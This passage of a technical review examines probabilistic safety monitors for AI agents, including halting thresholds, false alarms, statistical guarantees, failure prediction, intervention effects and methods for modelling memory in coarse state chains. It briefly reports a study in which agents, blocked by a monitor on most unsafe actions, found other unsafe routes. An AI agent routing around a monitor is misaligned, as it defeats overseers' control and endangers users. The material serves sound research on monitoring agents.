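| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 7.1% |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 32.7% |

The strictest halting rule reduced unsafe runs by 94 percent, but it also reduced completed tasks by 82 percent. Much of the safety gain came from stopping most runs, since random halting would have lowered the unsafe share to 7.1 percent. The chain's forecasts account for the further fall to 2.60 percent. Re-prompting left 14.07 percent of runs unsafe, compared with 32.7 percent for random halting at the same completion rate.

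The best setting depends on how bad an unsafe run is. Switching from re-prompting to the strictest halting rule prevents 11.5 unsafe runs but loses 37.3 completed tasks per 100 runs. The switch is worthwhile if an unsafe run is more than about 3.3 times as bad as an unfinished task, which is easily the case if the run starts a kitchen fire but not if it only misplaces a cup.

Counting whole runs, as Wang and colleagues do, is more informative than counting blocked actions. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Like many of the main findings in this field, this result comes from a single study.

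### Early warnings and false alarms on the road

The driving tests used Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The table shows the average number of seconds between the monitor's warning and the violation.

| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
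| Red light, second scenario | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, third scenario | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, first scenario | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, second scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms in safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

At θ = 0.3, the monitor warned of every violation and raised no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, which leaves little time to react. At θ = 0.7, the warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but every safe run also set off the alarm, so an alarm did not help distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

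The choice of scenarios may explain some of the long warning times. Wang and colleagues fitted the chains to scenarios known to produce violations. As an earlier section showed, when a chain is fitted to complete runs, its initial probability of a violation equals the share of those runs that ended in one. If more than 30 percent did, the probability of staying safe starts below the alarm threshold of 0.7 and the alarm sounds immediately.

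The monitor raised no false alarms at θ = 0.3, which is encouraging but weak evidence because the safe runs came from only six scenarios. If we treat each scenario as one independent test, a monitor with a 39 percent false-alarm rate would still have a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms in all six.

Wang and colleagues also describe the chain's probabilities as well calibrated. In a left-turn scenario, the chain gives a slow car a 47 percent risk of collision when no other road user has priority, and 57 percent when another vehicle does. It makes sense that the risk is higher in the second case, but calibration would also require about 47 percent of cars in the first case to go on to collide, and we can't check that from the warning times.

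### What does the guarantee cover?

Wang and colleagues give a formula for how much data the chain needs. Their target is to be 95 percent confident that the computed probability of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true one. The required number of visits to each coarse state is

n ≥ (1.1B)² × (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ′) × c,

where ε is 0.1, δ′ is 0.05 divided by the number of coarse states, and c is a number between about 0.06 and 0.25 that depends on the estimated probabilities. B measures how much a small error in one-step probabilities can grow into an error in the final risk. With four coarse states and B = 1, the formula requires between about 80 and 310 visits to each state. With B = 10, it requires 100 times as many.

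For the household agents, B ranged from 1 to 481, and Wang and colleagues estimate that certification needs between 530 and 100,000 runs. The upper figure looks too low. With B = 481, the formula requires more than 12 million visits to each state, so 100,000 runs would be enough only if each run visited every state more than 100 times on average. The 30 runs they used are far too few even by their own estimate, but they say they aimed to test whether the warnings were useful, not to certify the chains.

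For driving, B was between 10 million and 100 million because the car almost always stays in the same coarse state from one cycle to the next. This makes the estimated risk sensitive to small errors. If a state leads to a collision with probability 0.00001 per cycle and to a safe ending with the same probability, the risk of collision is 50 percent. If we estimate these probabilities as 0.000005 and 0.000015, each is off by only 0.000005, but the estimated risk is 25 percent.

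Wang and colleagues therefore use a weaker guarantee for driving, which needs only 185 to 1,016 runs. It works without the added counts and covers the probability of one particular violation from the start of a run. But for that probability, a chain fitted to complete runs only reproduces the observed share of bad endings, which we could count directly. The guarantee also doesn't cover the risk in the middle of a run, which a monitor has to act on.

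Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both guarantees cover only estimation error. The proof of the stronger one assumes that the real system is a Markov chain on the chosen coarse states. If "stove on" combines situations with different risks, the guarantee would cover only their average risk, even with 100,000 runs.

A monitor can be useful even when its probabilities are inaccurate, as long as it gives dangerous states a lower probability of staying safe than harmless ones. Someone can then use past runs to choose a good threshold. But a claim that an agent causes harm in fewer than 1 percent of runs requires an accurate probability, and a margin of error of 10 percentage points is too wide to support it.

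### Testing the chain before using it

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a method that tests whether a chain fits the data before using it to answer questions. It describes each step of a run by features such as the type of tool and any error code, and clusters similar steps into coarse states. It then fits a chain in which every run ends in either success or failure. The probability of success within d steps is

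R(d) = e (I − Qᵈ) N r, where N = (I − Q)⁻¹.

Here Q contains the probabilities of moving between working states, r lists the probability of moving from each working state directly to success, and e selects the starting state. N gives the average number of visits to each working state before the run ends. In the kitchen example, the agent visits "stove off" 6.13 times on average and, on each visit, leaves safely with probability 24/184. Multiplying these gives an 80 percent chance of eventual success. The full formula gives a 40 percent chance of success within five steps and 56 percent within ten.

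TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two tests:

- The order test fits a second chain that uses the last two coarse states. It rejects the original chain if the longer memory improves the fit by more than a penalty for the extra probabilities.
- The first-passage test compares the predicted and observed distributions of the time to success, among successful runs only.

The study ran both tests on simulated data with known answers. Both tests accepted all 30 datasets from a first-order chain. On 15 datasets with second-order memory, the first-passage test rejected none and the order test rejected all. A chain can therefore predict the timing of success well and still be wrong about the steps leading to it.

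Like the BIC comparison in the previous section, the order test can miss weaker memory. With five working states and 3,000 steps of data, a second-order chain has to improve prediction by about 0.06 bits per step to overcome the penalty. The memory in the simulated data improved prediction by several times that amount.

The first-passage test is also poorly suited to safety because it leaves out failed runs, so a chain could get the timing of every failure wrong and still pass. One could apply the same test to the time until harm, but this would require enough harmful runs to compare.

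In its final test, the study generated 400 runs for each of seven simulated agent frameworks, fitted a chain to half of them, and compared its predictions with the other half. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. However, the runs were themselves generated by a Markov chain, with only noisy features and some shortened runs as complications. The result shows that the method can recover a chain when there is one, but not that real agents behave like one, as the paper acknowledges. The study modeled its frameworks on public data that lacked the step-by-step detail the method needs.

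### Letting software choose the coarse states

In *ProbGuard*, people choose the questions that define the coarse states. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a decision tree from an agent's logs. Each branch point is a question, such as whether the agent has written any files yet, chosen because it most reduces uncertainty about which tool the agent will use next. The end points of the tree are the coarse states.

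Tool use is easy to observe, but it doesn't predict risk well. Deleting records uses the same tool whether or not there is a backup, so separating the two cases doesn't help the tree predict tool use. An analyst could instead build the tree to predict whether a run ends in harm, if the logs contained enough harmful runs.

*TriCEGAR* also leaves the choice of tool open by producing a Markov decision process. The model checker Storm then computes the lowest probability of failure over all possible ways of choosing tools. Koohestani and colleagues suggest warning the user when this probability is too high, but it describes only the best case. If testing an update first leads to failure 1 percent of the time and deploying it directly leads to failure 30 percent of the time, the result is 1 percent even for an agent that always deploys directly. The highest probability would be a safer basis for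 a warning, but even that would be zero for a failure that has never occurred in the logs, because *TriCEGAR* gives unobserved moves a probability of zero.

Koohestani and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 abnormal sequences of file operations, all randomly generated. It detected unusual lengths and unusual balances of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the balance. They suspect that some coarse states are too broad. They plan to look for predicted paths to failure that never occur in the logs and split the states responsible, but they have not yet implemented this step.

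The current version also checks only numbers, flags and collections, not the meaning of a text. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to group similar actions and observations before learning a probabilistic automaton from an agent's runs. This grouping could capture more of the meaning, but actions or observations with similar wording or purpose may still differ in risk.

### Evidence from real runs

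Researchers have also tried to predict failure from real agents' runs. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Cho and colleagues sorted the steps of runs into a finite set of states. Using complete runs, they reached an AUROC of 0.941 on telecom support tasks and 0.799 on software tasks.

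Scores like these can be high even if the predictor uses no information from the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 runs. But within either task it gives every run the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 and an operator can't use it to decide which run to stop.

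To remove this effect, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. Their data included about 80,000 coding runs by Llama-3 models, 67,000 by a Qwen model, and almost 7,000 runs by 17 models on other kinds of work. Early in a run, the predictors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55, but under a fixed budget, stopping runs early was worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. Predictions were better later in a run and for weaker agents.

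These results concern task failure rather than harm. Some harms may be easier to foresee because they have a visible first step, such as turning on the stove. But differences between tasks could also explain part of *ProbGuard*'s success with household agents. If most of the training runs for a task were unsafe, its chain starts below the threshold, and the monitor halts every new run immediately. This prevents accidents, but it doesn't show that the monitor can tell a dangerous run of a task from a safe one. Reporting results separately for safe and unsafe runs of the same task would show whether it can.

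### When a warning changes the outcome

A forecast describes what happens if nobody acts on it, but people monitor agents so that they can intervene. The formula behind TraceToChain can estimate the effect of a small intervention. Suppose a reminder makes the kitchen agent turn the stove off in half of the cases where it would have walked out. The agent visits "stove on" an average of 3.33 times per run, the reminder redirects 3 percent of moves from there, and a run that reaches "stove off" ends safely with probability 0.80. The estimated increase in the probability of a safe end is 3.33 × 0.03 × 0.80, or 8 percentage points. Solving the model's equations again with the changed probabilities gives 8.9. The calculation assumes that the reminder changes nothing else.

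Real interventions often have other effects. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict whether an agent would fail. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its instructions. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

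pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d).

On question-answering tasks, every version of the intervention cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64 percent to less than 39 percent. The best version left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged. On household tasks, warnings raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8 percent to 8.6 percent. In a pilot, the intervention had turned about 12 percent of failing runs into successes and about 56 percent of successful runs into failures. It could therefore raise the success rate only if more than 82 percent of runs would fail without it, and about 89 percent did.

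Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would gain only 4 to 8 percentage points, because agents often handle interruptions badly. An accurate Markov chain would have the same problem, so a developer should test the forecast and the response together. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions over the same number of attempts. Otherwise a restart may seem to help when the agent succeeded only because it had a second try.

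### Why an old chain can fail after deployment

The next table shows how three changes would affect the kitchen agent. A chain fitted before deployment would still give a risk of 35 percent when the stove is on and 20 percent for a whole run.

| Change | Chance per step of walking out with the stove on | Real risk with the stove on | Real risk for a whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 35% | 20% |
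| Warnings lead the agent to turn the stove off | 1% | 7% | 4% |
| A model update makes the agent leave sooner | 12% | 52% | 30% |
| The user calls three times as often | 15.5% | 61% | 35% |

If warnings work, refitting the chain to new data can make things worse. With θ = 0.7, the original chain triggers a warning whenever the stove is on, because the probability of staying safe is only 65 percent. After the warnings have reduced the risk, a chain fitted to the new runs puts that probability at 93 percent, so the monitor stops warning and the risk returns to its old level. *ProbGuard* avoids this cycle because it doesn't update its chain during use, but its probabilities stop being accurate once the agent has received a warning. Recording in the coarse state whether the agent has been warned would distinguish the two cases, but it would also require new runs with warnings.

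A model update may change any of the transition probabilities, but the coarse states can still help an operator notice. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one of these probabilities rose from 6 to 12 percent, an operator needs about 350 observed moves with the stove on from each version of the model, or about 105 runs. Comparing only how many runs ended in the hazard state would take about 320 runs of each version. This advantage disappears if the update affects something the coarse states don't record.

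A change in inputs can make the chain wrong even when the agent stays the same. In the last row of the table, the agent still walks out 25 percent of the time after a call and 1.25 percent of the time otherwise. Only the share of steps that follow a call has changed, from 20 to 60 percent. If the coarse states recorded calls, the old probabilities of walking out would still be correct, and the operator would only need to update how often users call.

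## What can be done when the coarse process has memory?

The kitchen chain is easy to repair because we know its coarse states leave out whether the user has just called. Usually a developer knows only that the coarse process has memory. The missing information then has to come from the recorded history, a guess about hidden states, or a closer look at the fine states. All three approaches need data, and some of the repaired models are much harder to interpret than the original chain.

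### Remembering more steps

The most direct remedy is to predict the next coarse state from the last k coarse states. This is exact if the partition is k-lumpable, but with m coarse states the transition table has up to m^k rows. Ten coarse states and k = 3 give 1,000 rows with nine free probabilities each, or 9,000, compared with 90 for a first-order chain. Observing each row 100 times on average takes 100,000 steps instead of 1,000, and the histories that lead to a rare accident will appear much less often than the average row.

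A longer memory can make a model worse when there is too little data. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, try to tell machine-written text from human text. They use a small language model to measure how surprising each token is, sort these values into levels, and count the transitions between levels. They then check whether a text's transition matrix is closer to one from known machine texts or one from human texts. The table gives the AUROC for six levels; guessing would give 0.5.

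| Memory (steps) | Possible transitions | AUROC, 300 reference texts of each kind | AUROC, 1,200 of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| 2 | 216 | 0.815 | 0.828 |
| 3 | 1,296 | 0.750 | 0.759 |
| 4 | 7,776 | 0.647 | 0.730 |

More reference texts helped the longest memory most, but each text under test had only 100 to 200 tokens, far too few to fill a table with 7,776 cells. There was also little to gain from a longer memory, since in a separate measurement, knowing the level two tokens back improved prediction by less than 0.01 bits per token for both human and GPT-5-chat texts. A longer memory needs much less data for a process like the three-state cycle in the third section, where only three two-step histories occur.

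### Recording where the system came from

Often it is enough to add a small part of the history to the coarse state. For the walker on eight positions, the fitted chain underestimates the travel time from pair A to pair D because it mixes outward trips with return trips. We can separate them by adding a label to each coarse state that records whether the walker visited A or D more recently. From B, the walker moves to C with probability 1/7 if it was last in A and 2/9 if it was last in D. The chain without labels uses 1/6 in both cases.

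The labeled chain has six states instead of four, because the label splits each state except A and D in two. It predicts the correct average of 60 steps between the two targets in each direction. The labeled process still isn't Markov, because two walkers in the same labeled state can be at different positions within a pair, so some predictions about the walk between the targets can still be wrong.

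Fujisaki, Suetani and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markov-Type Analysis and Diffusion Map Analysis for Molecular Dynamics Trajectory of Chignolin*, tested such labels on 75,000 snapshots from a single 750-nanosecond simulation of a very small protein. In the labeled model, the protein took an average of 13 nanoseconds to get from the folded shape to a misfolded one and 7.8 nanoseconds to get back. The model's distributions of these times agreed well with those measured directly from the trajectory and seemed to settle with less data.

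The main drawback is that every piece of data must go back to the last visit to a target. Aristoff and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible and can reduce the amount of usable data. A short fragment that starts in the middle of the row, for example, has no label. For an agent, a developer could label each step by the last checkpoint the agent reached, such as a passed or failed test, but only if the log goes back that far.

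### Correcting the weights

The two-matrix method proposed by Aristoff and colleagues in 2026 doesn't require labels. It uses one transition matrix for long-run shares, another for first-passage times, and both for committors. The right weights for each matrix are hard to get because fragments of runs started at convenient points generally don't contain the fine states in the right proportions.

We could correct the proportions by giving some fragments more weight than others. With a fixed partition, this doesn't help if each fragment is one step long. All the fragments that start in the same coarse state get the same new weight, and it cancels when we divide by the row total. RiteWeight, which Kania, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *RiteWeight*, introduced, gets around this by changing the partition repeatedly:

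1. Give every one-step fragment a weight, for example the same weight for all.
2. Choose some starting points at random as centers, and group each fragment with the nearest center.
3. Estimate the transition matrix from the weighted fragments and find its stationary distribution.
4. Multiply all the weights in each group by a common factor, so that they add up to the group's stationary probability.
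5. Choose new groups and repeat until the weights settle, then average them over the last rounds.

The walker example shows why new groups help. Suppose we have unlimited, equally weighted one-step fragments from every position, and we send the walker back to position 2 on the step after it reaches D. To simplify the arithmetic, we alternate between two groupings of the middle positions instead of choosing groupings at random.

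| Round | Groups of middle positions | Predicted steps from A to D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 36 |
| 2 | {3}, {4, 5}, {6} | 72 |
| 3 | {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 57.75 |
| 4 | {3}, {4, 5}, {6} | 60 |

The first round gives the ordinary chain's answer, and it gives position 4 twice the weight of position 5 because they are in different groups. The second round groups them together using those weights, so its matrix is different. By the fourth round, the weights of positions 1 to 6 and the total weight of D are exactly right, and further rounds don't change them. Positions 7 and 8 are never separated, so they keep equal weights even though the real walker is always sent back before it reaches position 8. This error doesn't affect the result, because both positions lead straight back to position 2.

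Kania and colleagues tested RiteWeight on a 208-microsecond simulation of Trp-cage, another small protein. At lag times of one nanosecond or less, an ordinary model with 50 states underestimated the folding time by a factor of ten or more. RiteWeight used only ten groups at a time and matched the folding time measured directly from the simulation, though that measurement is uncertain because it comes from at most 20 folding events. In another test, where the data heavily overrepresented some shapes, RiteWeight recovered the long-run distribution with ten groups, while a single correction with fixed groups failed to do so even with 50,000.

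The method can't add moves that are missing from the data. Kania and colleagues note that their tests used dense data and that sparser data may need some smoothing. The fragments must also show what the system would normally do next. If a monitor stops an agent whenever the agent looks dangerous, the logs don't show what would have happened next, and reweighting can't restore it. The features that define the groups must also separate situations with different futures. If those features don't distinguish a saved state with a backup from one without, the two will always end up in the same group.

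For agents, this approach would be most useful when a developer can restart runs from saved states. The developer could collect many fragments from risky situations and then reweight them to match ordinary use. In the example where fragments covered positions 3 to 6 evenly, the fitted chain gave a 33 percent risk of harm. Reweighting toward runs that start at position 3 would lower that estimate to the true 20 percent.

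### Inferring a hidden state

A hidden Markov model, in which unobserved states produce the visible records, can exactly describe the agent that is sometimes careful and sometimes sloppy. It uses three states, and the careful and sloppy states both produce the record "working".

Let b be the probability that the agent is now sloppy. After another step without harm, this becomes

b′ = [0.10(1 − b) + 0.85b] / (1 − 0.1b).

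The numerator is the probability that the agent avoids harm and is sloppy afterwards, and the denominator is the probability that it avoids harm. After a restart, b is 0. Applying the formula repeatedly from there gives the rising risks in the second section's table, which the visible chain misses. A monitor needs to store only b, not the whole log.

If we don't know the probabilities, the Baum–Welch algorithm can estimate them. It starts with a guess and calculates how likely each hidden state was at each step of the log. It then uses those likelihoods as fractional counts to estimate new probabilities, and repeats. Each round's estimates fit the data at least as well as the last round's, but the algorithm can converge on a poor solution, so analysts usually try several starting guesses. The switching model that Carson and Reisizadeh tested on language models' reasoning also uses hidden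 states.

A model that predicts perfectly may still be wrong about the hidden states. These three agents all restart with a careful step after harm:

| | Original agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful step leads to a sloppy one | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Sloppy step leads to a careful one | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sloppy step leads to harm | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Share of working steps that are sloppy | 40% | 20% | 80% |

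Any given log that begins with a restart has the same probability under all three agents, so no amount of such data can tell them apart. The timing of harm depends only on the sum of the first three rows and the product of the first and third, which are 0.25 and 0.01 for all three. But the agents differ in how dangerous a sloppy step is, which matters to someone deciding whether to halt an agent caught being sloppy. Having a person check about a hundred randomly chosen working steps for sloppiness would usually show which agent it is, because their shares of sloppy steps differ so much.

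### Merging histories with the same future

A hidden Markov model requires guessing the number of hidden states. The causal states described in the second section, which group histories with the same predicted future, instead come directly from the visible process. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced them in 1989. Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield later proved that no other summary of the past predicts as well while storing less information.

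Suppose a log records both opening and closing a file as "access". When no file is open, the agent opens one with probability 1/2 and otherwise does something else. When a file is open, the agent always closes it next. Another access is therefore certain after an odd number of accesses since the last non-access, and has probability 1/2 after an even number. A Markov chain that uses only the last ten steps can't give the correct probability when all ten were accesses, because those steps don't determine whether the total is odd or even. Two causal states, odd and even, are enough to give the correct probabilities once the log contains at least one non-access.

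Estimating causal states takes a lot of data, because we have to compare what follows many histories before we can merge any. With ten coarse states, there are up to 1,000 histories of length three, just as in a third-order chain. A hidden Markov model can also be much smaller than a causal-state model, because the past doesn't have to determine its current state. Modeling the careful-and-sloppy agent takes three hidden states but infinitely many causal states.

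Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, develops a related idea for controllers with limited memory. The original Myhill–Nerode theorem is about machines that accept or reject strings. Two beginnings of a string are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always leads the machine to accept both or reject both. Nixon treats two sequences of observations as equivalent if no controller with a given amount of memory could tell them apart by acting and observing what follows, up to a fixed time limit. Exactly one smallest model merges equivalent sequences and still gives every such controller the right probabilities for its observations.

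If the controllers may also use the step number, the smaller model gives exact expected values for any goal that depends only on their observations and actions. These goals exclude harm that the agent can't observe. An agent that exposes customer data without receiving any sign of it has the same observations as one that doesn't, so this method could merge a harmful history with a harmless one. To prevent this, an analyst would have to add the exposure to the observations. The direct procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it compares every history up to the time limit. With ten possible observations and a limit of ten steps, there are about 11 billion histories.

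### Adding a memory kernel

Another approach keeps the coarse states and corrects the chain's predictions for the effects of memory. Let C(n) be the matrix of probabilities of moving between coarse states in n steps, measured directly from the data. For a Markov chain, C(n + 1) is C(n) times the one-step matrix. The generalized master equation adds a term for each earlier step:

C(n + 1) = C(n)K₁ + C(n − 1)K₂ + … + C(0)Kₙ₊₁.

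The matrices K₁, K₂ and so on make up the memory kernel. C(0) is the identity matrix, so K₁ is the one-step matrix C(1), and K₂ is C(2) − C(1)², the two-step error in the Chapman–Kolmogorov test. We can calculate each later K from the ones before it. If the K matrices become small after a few steps, we can drop the later ones and still predict far ahead.

For the careful-and-sloppy agent, the fitted chain gives a 4 percent chance of harm two steps after the last harm, but the real chance is zero. K₂ therefore contains a correction of −4 percentage points. Later corrections of this kind shrink by 21 percent per step, so after ten more steps they are less than a tenth of that size.

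As the memory gets longer, a kernel gains entries more slowly than a higher-order chain. With ten coarse states and a memory of three steps, the kernel has 300 entries and the third-order chain has 10,000. However, the kernel requires accurate measurements at every short lag. Each of its matrices is computed by subtracting others, so small errors in the data can become large relative to the result. The kernel also describes only what happens on average after a given coarse state, so a monitor would need a different model or more coarse states to get the risk after a particular sequence of events.

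### Letting false alarms choose the next split

If we have access to the fine states, we can change the partition instead of adding history. Partition refinement, described in the second section, separates any two states whose probabilities differ, even if the difference has nothing to do with harm. Counterexample-guided refinement splits states only when checking a particular safety property requires it. It starts with a coarse model that includes every possible move and uses a model checker to check whether the property holds. If the checker finds a violation, the method tests whether the real system could produce it. If it couldn't, the violation is called spurious, and the step where the real system can no longer follow it shows which coarse state to split.

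Take the earlier example in which a search opens files only as read-only while other tasks open writable ones, and add a menu that offers deletion only for writable files. We want to show that an agent that starts by searching can't delete a file. The coarse states are "searching", "file open", "menu open" and "deleted", so the middle two each merge a read-only state with a writable one. One round goes as follows:

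1. The checker finds a path to harm: searching → file open → menu open → deleted.
2. We work backward along it. Only the menu of a writable file leads to deletion, and only an open writable file leads to that menu.
3. No search opens a writable file, so the path is spurious.
4. We split "file open" into "read-only file open" and "writable file open".

The model still contains the path searching → read-only file open → menu open → deleted, because the two menus share a coarse state. A second round splits "menu open" too, which leaves no path from searching to deletion. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, give a twelve-state example in which a spurious path also remains after the first split.

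When the property limits a probability, one path is usually not enough to violate it. If the limit is 1 percent and each path to harm has a probability of 0.3 percent, it takes four paths to exceed the limit. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2017) therefore uses a set of paths whose total probability exceeds the limit, for systems whose states are only partly observable. Chadha and Viswanathan show that a finite set or tree of paths can't represent every violation, and use a small decision process instead. Finding the smallest one is computationally hard, but a fast algorithm can find one from which nothing can be removed without losing the violation.

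Refinement begins only when the checker finds a violation in the coarse model. A fitted chain isn't a safe starting point, because it averages over the members of each coarse state and can underestimate the risk. The checker may then find no violation, and the method will stop too early. An interval chain avoids this by allowing for the worst member of each state.

For a language model agent, the harder part is deciding whether a path is spurious. We can try to reproduce it from a saved state, but 100 failed attempts don't show that the path is impossible. If the attempts are independent, they show with 95 percent confidence that the path's probability from that state is below about 3 percent.

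### Choosing a remedy

None of these methods can recover a difference that has not affected the data, such as a missing backup that no run has yet needed. If the difference has affected the data, the choice of method depends on which prediction is wrong and what data are available.

| Remedy | What it repairs | Data needed | Can a person read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of k steps | Memory that ends after k steps | Enough to fill up to m^k rows | Only if m and k are small |
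| History labels | Average times between two target sets | Runs that reach back to the last target visited | Yes, the table at most doubles in size |
| Two matrices with RiteWeight | Long-run shares and average first-passage times, plus average committors if the system is reversible | Dense fragments, which can be short | Yes, as two ordinary tables |
| Hidden Markov model | Long memory caused by a few hidden states | Long sequences, and some labeled steps to identify the states | Yes, if the hidden states have a clear meaning |
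| Causal states | Any memory that the recorded history reveals | Enough to compare what follows many histories | Only if there are few of them |
| Memory kernel | Average probabilities over time | Accurate transition matrices at every short lag | Hardly, because its entries can be negative |
| Counterexample-guided refinement | False alarms about one safety property | A fine model that can show whether a path is possible | Usually, because each split has a known reason |
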